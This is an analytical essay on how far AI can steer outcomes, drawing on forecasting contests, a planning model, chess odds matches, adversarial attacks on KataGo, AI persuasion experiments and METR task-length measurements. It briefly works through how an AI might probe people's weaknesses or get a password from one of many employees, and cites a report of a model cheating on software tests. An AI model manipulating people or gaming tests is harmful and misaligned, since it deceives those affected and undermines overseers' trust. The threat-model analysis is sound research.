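On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times, AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants forecast things such as the price of oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a ship would spread to people who had not been on board. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

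The cup is an open competition with about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on the ranking. *Astral Codex Ten's The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the writer Scott Alexander's blog, reports that people took the top two places in the spring cup and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer cup, that AI was fortieth. The best human forecasters also don't necessarily enter. *Telling the Future's Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

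The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, another continuing comparison of AI models with human forecasters. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and a program generates others from databases of conflicts, prices and economic statistics. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap between the models and superforecasters had probably closed.

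Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would compare with newer AI systems on newer questions. It adds in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but both points are fair.

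The market questions have a further weakness, because forecasters see the market price and can copy it. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they were given. None did reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Two forecasters who stay close to the price will get similar scores even if one has much better judgement.

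### Level with the best people, or far beyond them

These results make it likely that the best AI systems now match the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cited a projection that this would happen by mid-2027, so progress has been faster than projected. But a tie is consistent both with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not *meaningfully outperform* trained people and with AI passing the human level on its way to becoming much better. According to Astral Codex Ten, another year or two of results should show which is happening.

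Some AI developers have made large profits on prediction markets. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. His AI could search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, so the profit doesn't prove that it was more accurate than the best people on any given question. When Alexander asked whether the feat could be repeated, the developer said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money.

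Alexander and the researcher Daniel Reeves disagree about how much forecasting can still improve. In a 2010 study, Reeves and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports results and 6% for cinema takings. Reeves thinks the remaining uncertainty may be mostly irreducible. In *Astral Codex Ten*'s *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that a small percentage can represent a large advance. A model that used each team's record was 0.8 percentage points better than one that used only which team was playing at home, and the market was another 0.4 points better, a gain half as large as the one from using the teams' records. Alexander adds that leagues deliberately match teams evenly to keep games exciting, which makes sport a poor guide to how predictable the world is. He puts the chance that AI will forecast far better than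 the best people at about 70%.

His point about sport is convincing, but it doesn't show that politics is any more predictable. Elections can be close for similar reasons, since parties change their policies and candidates to win back voters.

Even without further gains in accuracy, AI makes forecasts much cheaper and faster. A forecast from a team of superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while an AI can produce one in ten minutes for a few dollars. A planner could therefore compare thousands of options instead of three or four, although the wider search would make the optimiser's curse worse.

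There is no comparable evidence about long-range forecasts by AI. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months, and capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check their predictions over several years. Alexander asked two AI systems for the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three forecasts may rely on the same evidence, and nobody can check them for years.

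New technology may be especially hard to forecast. *Astral Codex Ten's The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which can fail when something unprecedented is happening. Some experts think the errors could still be bad luck, because the forecasts all depend on the same underlying trend and would tend to be wrong together.

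### When short-range forecasts are enough

If society is unpredictable more than a few years ahead, a planner with a distant goal may still succeed by correcting course. The economists Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, worked out how much long-range accuracy is worth to such a planner. In their model, the planner tries to keep a setting *X* close to an ideal value θ that changes over time. The setting might be a factory's output or a tax rate. In each period the planner pays

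$$\tfrac{1}{2}(X_{\text{new}}-\theta)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\,(X_{\text{new}}-X_{\text{old}})^2$$

The first term is the loss from being badly adapted to current conditions. The second is the loss from changing the setting, scaled by α. This second loss is *convex*, so large changes cause disproportionately more loss than small ones. One change of ten units causes ten times as much loss as ten changes of one unit. Early warning is therefore valuable because it lets the planner spread a change over several periods.

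The planner also receives new forecasts of each future period as time passes. A poor five-year forecast does limited damage if a good one-year forecast replaces it before the event.

The best policy is to set *X* to a weighted average of its old value and the ideal values expected now and in the future. If α is 1 and the planner discounts losses by 5% per period, the old value and the current ideal value each get 39% of the weight. The ideal values for the next three periods get 14%, 5% and 2%, and all later ones together get about 1%.

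A simple case shows why distant forecasts matter so little. Suppose the ideal value is going to jump from 0 to 10 and stay there, and a planner whose setting is at 0 learns about the jump in advance. With no discounting of later costs, the lowest total cost the planner can achieve is:

| Periods of notice | Total cost if α = 1 | Total cost if α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 135.1 |
| 1 | 23.6 | 108.4 |
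| 2 | 22.5 | 94.3 |
| 3 | 22.4 | 86.7 |
| 5 | 22.4 | 80.5 |
| 10 | 22.4 | 78.2 |
| Unlimited | 22.4 | 78.1 |

When α is 1, a single period of notice provides about 85% of the saving that unlimited notice would. When changes are ten times as expensive, it takes three periods of notice to provide the same share. In both cases, notice beyond ten periods is practically worthless, because the planner wouldn't start to adjust that early.

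Millner and Heyen get a similar result for uncertain forecasts. In their model, the planner divides a fixed total amount of accuracy among forecasts for different distances ahead. The planner assigns most of it to the next one to four periods and very little to anything beyond ten, even when changes are expensive, because better forecasts of the distant future will arrive later. If those later forecasts are ignored, a small improvement in a long-range forecast often looks more valuable than the same improvement at short range, since the distant future is more uncertain and early warning saves money.

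A period in the model is the time between forecast updates, so ten periods could be ten days or ten years. If the planner gets new forecasts every quarter, ten periods last two and a half years, which is well within the range where Tetlock's experts still did better than chance.

This weakens Barak and Edelman's argument, because a short-term advantage can compound. If an AI chief executive makes slightly better decisions each quarter, so that its company grows 1% faster per quarter than a rival that started at the same size, the company will be 2.2 times as large as the rival after twenty years. Neither company needs a twenty-year forecast. Barak and Edelman can reply that a human chief executive with AI advisers would have the same advantage. That may be right about who would win, but in making this reply they would concede that long-term steering can work without long-term prediction.

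### One-shot and irreversible choices

The model assumes that the planner can always change the setting later. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) contrasts this with a farmer who chooses a crop at the start of the season and can't replace it when the weather turns out badly. An accurate forecast made after planting comes too late to help the farmer choose. The same applies to a country deciding whether to start a war or release a self-spreading organism. Before making such a choice, the planner needs a forecast that covers the whole period of its consequences.

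The model also treats all errors of the same size alike. Being 10 units from the ideal always counts as a loss of 50, and the planner then carries on. But a real company that goes bankrupt or a real government that falls cannot use next year's forecast to recover. If some errors are fatal, warnings of those errors may be far more valuable than the model implies.

Millner and Heyen acknowledge a third limit, which matters more for steering. Their planner adapts to a world that changes regardless of what the planner does. They think the model suits a town adapting to climate change, but not global efforts to prevent it, because those efforts alter the future being forecast. An AI trying to bring about a particular future would also alter what it was forecasting. It would need to know how the future depends on its own actions, and a forecast of what will happen anyway doesn't provide that.

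### Predicting events and bringing them about

Questions in forecasting tournaments are mostly about what will happen, whereas a planner needs to know what would happen under each available action. *Astral Codex Ten's The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of whether the American economy would be worse in 2027 if the Democrats won the 2026 elections. The correct answer could be yes simply because a bad economy in 2026 would help the Democrats win and then continue into 2027. It would be a mistake to use that answer to decide how to vote.

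About a year before that post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions of this sort than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected this ability to improve gradually and thought it was still below that of top superforecasters. Testing causal forecasts is harder still, because only one of the possible actions takes place. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what difference it makes. Real societies are harder to predict than Freeciv, but the game may show how much less accurate an AI's causal forecasts are than its ordinary ones.

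For other goals, an agent could achieve more than forecasting records suggest, because uncertainty that an observer can't reduce may be easy to remove by acting. The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge could hardly predict which families would face eviction, but a government could prevent many evictions by paying the overdue rent of any family that received a notice, without knowing years in advance which families those would be. Similarly, an outside forecaster might give a 50% chance that two ministers will meet next month, while the official who arranges their diaries can make the meeting almost certain.

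People can also accurately forecast events they can't control, such as eclipses. Forecasting records are therefore most informative about plans that depend on events the planner can't influence. If a plan needs five independent political events to go the right way, and the best forecasters give each a 70% chance, the plan has about a 17% chance of success. A better forecaster might find a more promising plan, but couldn't make this one reliable.

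## Contests with opponents: board games and persuasion

Political events usually depend on people, some of whom may want a different result from the one the planner wants. A rival company or a hostile government may change its behaviour to defeat the planner, whereas the weather doesn't respond to anyone's plans. Suppose each of the twenty switches on the wall has a 5% chance per hour of slipping off, so that on average one slips off every hour. An agent that resets the wall every hour will find all twenty on at 36% of its visits. If an opponent instead chooses to turn off one switch just before each visit, the agent will never find all twenty on, even though the average loss is still one switch per hour.

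Board games allow the clearest measurements of steering against an opponent, because the rules define success exactly and players have recorded millions of results.

### From ratings to results

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

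A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives Magnus Carlsen's 2882 as the highest rating any person has reached and puts the best chess programs above 3600. With that gap, Carlsen at his peak would score about 1.6 points in a hundred games. This figure is approximate because programs get their ratings mainly by playing one another.

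The formula can also convert a score into a rating difference. A player who scores a fraction *s* of the points performs 400 log₁₀(*s*/(1 − *s*)) rating points above the opposition. We can use this to work out how much material a program's skill can replace, by making the program start without one of its pieces, which chess players call giving odds.

### How much skill can replace

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that learned by playing against itself. In March 2024 the ordinary version, starting without a knight, lost 7–3 to the grandmaster David Navara in fast games, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. The developers then trained a network specifically for games in which it starts a piece down. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that it beat another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, with 14 wins,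 2 draws and 2 losses. Against a third, Awonder Liang, it won 6 games, drew 7 and lost 1, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds-playing versions on his home computers, has reported many of the later results, including those in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) and in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025).

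| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time for each human player | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, former US champion | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 3.5–4.5 |
| A knight | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 8.5–0.5 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
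| A queen | Players near the top of an online ranking | 1 minute | 363–83 |

In Jerusalem, Leela played without a rook and won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. That is 71% of the points, which corresponds to a performance 155 rating points above its opponents' average of 2166. Leela therefore performed at 2321, about the level of a good national master. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that in slow games an even match would need an opponent rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds. If Leela's full strength is about 3600, playing without a knight lowers its playing strength by roughly 1,000 rating points and playing without a rook by roughly 1,200.

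If playing without a rook weakened a human master by the same amount, a master who gave a rook to an equal would score about one point in a thousand games. Beating that opponent at rook odds is therefore a target of about ten bits, with the master as the baseline. Ten bits is probably an overestimate, because human masters make more mistakes than a program would when trying to win with an extra piece.

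Leela keeps as many pieces on the board as possible. Kaufman explains that being behind nine units of material to eight is better than being behind five to four. A crowded board also gives the opponent more chances to go wrong. In Jerusalem, no player with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another chess program, beat Leela at rook odds, and some lost with 90–92%. If a player has a 1% chance of a serious error on each move, the chance of at least one is 26% in thirty moves and 51% in seventy. Leela therefore only has to keep the game going until the opponent makes a mistake, without predicting what it will be.

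Opponents make fewer mistakes when they have more time. When Leela gave a rook to leading grandmasters in games of a few minutes, it performed at 2909, almost 600 points above its slow games in Jerusalem. In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to finish ahead of a version that gave up its queen for only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that grandmasters and other masters played more than 400 games with three minutes each plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast-chess players, came out ahead, by 20–14, and he had a losing record after his first day. Skill can therefore make up for a lot of missing material, but how much depends on how long the opponent has to think and how much practice they have had.

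### Losing to an unusual opponent

Leela's results are against people who mostly play ordinary chess. A more worrying example from Go shows what can happen when an opponent looks for a particular program's weaknesses. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any person. In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*).

The attacking program learned to let KataGo build a connected ring of stones around some of the attacker's stones, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack won nearly every game against the original KataGo. It worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions before each move, so more computation didn't fix the flaw in its judgement. One of the paper's authors learned the attack and, without a computer's help, convincingly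 beat several superhuman programs.

Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C even more easily. No rating could have predicted that the human author, who would lose badly to KataGo in an ordinary game, could beat it by playing one particular kind of game.

KataGo's developer responded by training it on examples of the attack. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers adapted an earlier attacker to the December 2023 version of KataGo, and it won 65% of its games. After the developer added positions from this attacker to KataGo's training, another adapted attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched about 65,000 positions per move. The training made the attack harder and may have narrowed the range of tricks that work, but it didn't remove the weakness. People could easily handle the positions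 involved correctly.

Suppose a program makes a fatal mistake in one situation out of every thousand. If its opponents reach situations at random, it will succeed 99.9% of the time. An opponent who can test 1,000 situations on a copy of the program has a 63% chance of finding a mistake, and one who can test 5,000 has a 99% chance. The opponent can then trigger that mistake repeatedly. A system's reliability in ordinary use is therefore almost no guide to how it will do against someone who has studied it.

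The attackers needed a copy of KataGo that stayed the same while they practised on it. Leela's human opponents have a similar advantage. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how a player who had already beaten one knight-odds version returned and beat the other with a 250-year-old line of play. An AI that nobody could test in private, or that changed often, would be harder to exploit in this way.

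An AI could also search for weaknesses in people. It can't replay a conversation with the same person thousands of times, so it would have to practise on other people or on simulations. If it practised on a simulation, it might learn tricks that work only there, as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent did when it trained in an imitation of a video game.

### AI against expert persuaders

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they stress self-interest because many tests of AI persuasion require very little of participants. Some only measure whether participants believe a claim, while others involve a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any pressure.

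The largest comparison of AI with skilled persuaders so far is by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

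The researchers tried hard to find people who could win. They held a four-round tournament for 1,154 online workers and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid them to prepare. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

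| Human persuaders | Number | Average change in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from the experiment they took part in, and the other leads come from all three experiments combined. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point on average, which could have been due to chance. Among the 275 people in the first two experiments, the largest estimated individual effect was 9.9 points, compared with the AI's average of 13.9.

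The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote replies of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 in an average conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones.

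This fits part of Narayanan and Kapoor's theory, because they regard speed as the main human limitation and the reason machines dominate chess. But they also think speed is irrelevant in most areas, and it evidently matters in written persuasion. An AI that writes no faster than a person may be no more persuasive than a well-trained person, but nobody using an AI to persuade people has a reason to slow it down.

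### Whether the donations test the prediction

In the fourth experiment, 2,888 participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some first talked with an AI, some with one of 18 canvassers, and the rest were in a control group. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

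This action cost people real money, but it doesn't test the prediction. Donors gave at most £1 to a respected charity, and many were presumably glad to have given. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this kind of evidence when the sum was £20. A proper test would ask people to do something they would clearly regret, such as handing over their savings or breaking their employer's security rules, and no ethics committee would allow a study in which they went through with it.

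The results weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. If trained people were already near the limit of persuasion, an AI shouldn't have been able to move opinions about 50% further than champion debaters, or raise three times as much money as professionals. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the limit is much lower when a request threatens someone's interests, because people become suspicious and look for reasons to refuse. They also admit that they don't specify how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience. If slow typing counts as one, the prediction would be hard to refute.

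The effects had mostly faded when the researchers questioned 2,782 participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

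So one conversation is a poor way to keep someone's opinion in a target region. An agent that could talk to the same person every week might not need its effects to last, because it could renew them, just as the closed-loop agent at the wall resets the switches. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or get smaller each time.

### Moving an average and steering a person

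Suppose an AI talks to 100,000 voters and raises each one's chance of supporting a candidate from 50% to 52%. If the voters decide independently, the candidate can expect 52,000 votes instead of 50,000, give or take about 300. The AI can't tell which voters it has won over, but it has steered the total towards a higher vote share with high reliability. The same two-point effect would give it almost no control over the vote of one particular judge.

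In the experiments, 48% of participants who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. If a plan needs five such opponents to change their minds, and the conversations are independent, the AI has about a 2.5% chance of persuading them all. A person who succeeds 30% of the time has about a 0.24% chance. The AI is about ten times as likely to succeed, but its plan will still almost certainly fail. Participants could also change their opinions without consequences, and the experiments measured those opinions immediately after the conversation.

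An AI could improve its chances by choosing a goal that any one of many people could help it reach. If it needs one employee out of a thousand to give it a password, and each has a 1% chance of agreeing, it is almost certain to find one, even though nobody can predict what any individual employee will do. But having many targets helps only if failed attempts don't make later ones harder, and employees who refuse can warn the others. If each employee has a 10% chance of reporting the request and a 1% chance of agreeing to it, the AI has only about a 9% chance of getting the password before someone reports it.

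### What games leave out

An AI can practise a board game much more easily than it can practise persuasion. By June 2024 Leela had played over 2.5 billion games against itself, according to VnExpress. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants, the same number of 14-minute conversations would cost about £7 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly contrast AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess in a few hours of self-play, with self-driving cars, which have taken over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Chatbots already hold vast numbers of conversations, but their developers rarely learn what a user went on to do. Hackenburg and colleagues have withheld most of their transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with their effects could help someone train a more persuasive AI.

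Chess players also see the whole board, whereas real opponents hide their plans and a persuader can only guess what the other person is thinking. People outside a game can bring in an ally, rewrite the rules, disconnect the machine or stop listening, which a losing chess player can't do. Participants in the persuasion experiments were paid for their time, so they had a reason to stay.

Open settings can also favour the AI. A very capable AI could find allies, break rules, or take actions its opponents had never considered, so unawareness could be a problem for them as well as for the AI. We therefore can't infer from the superhuman results in chess whether an AI's advantage elsewhere would be larger or smaller than in chess. Those results do show that an agent can reliably beat an opponent whose moves it can't predict, even from a position that would be hopeless between equals.

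### Opponents with AI of their own

Barak and Edelman's comparison between an AI and human leaders assumes that the humans will also have AI systems working for them. Such help makes an enormous difference in chess. Kaufman's prize excluded anyone suspected of using a chess program, because an opponent with a program's help could turn an extra queen or rook into a win almost every time. From equal starting positions, most games between programs end in draws, as do most games of correspondence chess, where players may consult programs. The Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* explains that computer analysis has removed much of White's advantage from moving first. When both sides have superhuman help, their skill is nearly equal, so an extra piece becomes decisive again.

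Persuasion may work similarly, but these experiments didn't test this because each participant heard only one side of an argument. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting so that human persuaders couldn't use AI-written text. A canvasser with access to such text could presumably have matched the AI by sending its messages.

That canvasser would contribute very little, however. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it recommends. If the same becomes true of negotiation or military planning, people will keep up with a hostile AI only by letting their own AI make most of the decisions. Their protection would then depend on their AI being about as capable as the hostile one and pursuing their goals. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that if both sides in a contest of persuasion rely on the same few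 companies' systems, those companies can influence the outcome by deciding which positions their systems will argue for.

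## AI agents on long tasks: how success falls with length

A typical conversation in the persuasion experiments lasted 14 minutes, and a slow game of chess ends within a day. Many plans take much longer, and every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. The best-known measurements of how well AI systems perform long tasks come from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR tests them as *agents*, meaning that a program lets the model use tools, such as a computer's command line, and returns the results to the model until it finishes or reaches a limit.

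### How METR measures length

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length means the time a skilled person needs, so it measures difficulty rather than the AI's working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

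To estimate the human times, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then makes six separate attempts at each task. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or computer security, and a program can score the results. Finally, METR fits a curve for the probability of success on a task of length *t*, which we can write as

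$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is a quarter of *h* if β is 1 and a sixteenth of *h* if β is 0.5. An agent that solves some very long tasks but fails some short ones has a low β, so its two horizons are far apart.

A task counts as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. An agent that solves a thousand one-hour maths problems is repeating a one-hour task, and one that turns on two thousand switches one by one is repeating a task of a few seconds. A typical long task is repairing a complicated program in which each repair reveals another fault, so the agent has to keep track of what it has already tried.

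### From minutes to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the estimates in January 2026 with a larger set of 228 tasks. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of less than four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had one of 5 hours 20 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours, but the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

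The next model to take the lead, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but only five of the 228 test tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks for its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

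The upper end of this scale is uncertain because METR relied mostly on estimates of how long those tasks take people. In the January set, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

### If every minute carries the same risk

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI progress, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that an agent that fails half the time is hardly reliable. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so horizons at higher success rates probably have too. But it doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. Anyone estimating a 99% horizon therefore has to assume something about how success falls with task length.

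The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest assumption. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a sample:

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

If an agent's half-life is one hour, it completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. We would expect this pattern if a task were a chain of equally risky steps and failure at any step ruined the task.

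Under this model, the 80% horizon is log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes.

### Why the 80% horizons are shorter than that

We can compare the prediction with published figures. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (2025) lists METR's results for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview.

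| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the risk is constant | 80% horizon if the risk declines (*k* = 0.6) | Published 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 14 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 21 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 44 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | at least 5.2 hours | at least 2.4 hours | 4 hours |

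The first three rows use METR's original set of tasks. In every row, the published 80% horizon is shorter than a constant risk would imply. Ord has since given up the constant risk. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying lifetimes:

$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

The risk of failure per minute is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, usually about 0.6, and had hardly changed as models improved. For the people who attempted the tasks, it was about 0.37.

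| Length of task, compared with the 50% horizon | Success if the risk is constant | Success with *k* = 0.6 (AI agents) | Success with *k* = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Compared with a constant risk, a declining risk therefore gives an agent a better chance at tasks far beyond its usual range, but shortens the tasks it can do dependably. For Claude Opus 4.5, a constant risk implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a *k* of 0.6 implies about 15 seconds. Ord adds that METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Nobody knows which curve is right, so the length of task that agents can do almost without fail is very uncertain.

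Claude Opus 4.5 still falls short, with 27 minutes instead of 44. Ord had expected its *k* to be close to the human value, which would explain the gap, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other AI agents. Ord was puzzled and suspected the data were noisy.

That is plausible, because the estimate of 289 minutes had a margin of error from 110 to 1,268 minutes. If the true 50% horizon were 110 minutes, the 80% horizon would be 35 minutes under a constant risk and 17 minutes with a *k* of 0.6, so an estimate of 27 minutes would be unremarkable. METR also reads both horizons off the same fitted curve. Success on a few of the 14 longest tasks and failure on a few easy ones would flatten that curve, which would lengthen the 50% horizon and shorten the 80% one.

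A mixture of suitable and unsuitable tasks would have the same effect. If an agent had a half-life of 20 hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the rest, its 50% horizon over all the tasks would be 118 minutes. Its 80% horizon would be 21 minutes, whereas a single half-life of 118 minutes would give 38. The risk of failure appears to decline over time, even though it is constant within each task, because most early failures occur on the unsuitable tasks.

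There is good evidence for such a mixture. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters for planning, because trying again helps only if the next attempt might turn out differently. If every task had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, an agent that could recognise success would complete 98% of them within six attempts. If only the mixed third has that chance, six attempts raise the agent's success rate from 50% to 66%. Someone who knew in advance which tasks the agent always completes could rely on it completely for those, but would have to give up the other two-thirds.

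### Ordinary work inside AI companies

Many tasks at work are less tidy than the ones METR uses. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often agents completed the company's researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

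These figures are also inconsistent with a constant risk of failure. If the risk were constant, doubling the length of a task would square its success rate, so 46% would fall to 21%, but OpenAI reported 35%. Success again depended heavily on the kind of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

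Naam argues that data like these discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. After adjusting in the agents' favour for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections based on METR's chart give horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Part of the gap comes from how METR times people. The professionals it times are new to each task, and an expert who already knew the project might finish up to ten times faster. That still leaves a gap of three or four times, probably because real work is messy. Naam's figures are strong evidence against treating a 40-hour horizon as a week of an experienced employee's work, but weaker evidence that progress has stalled, since OpenAI's own success rates at least doubled in seven months.

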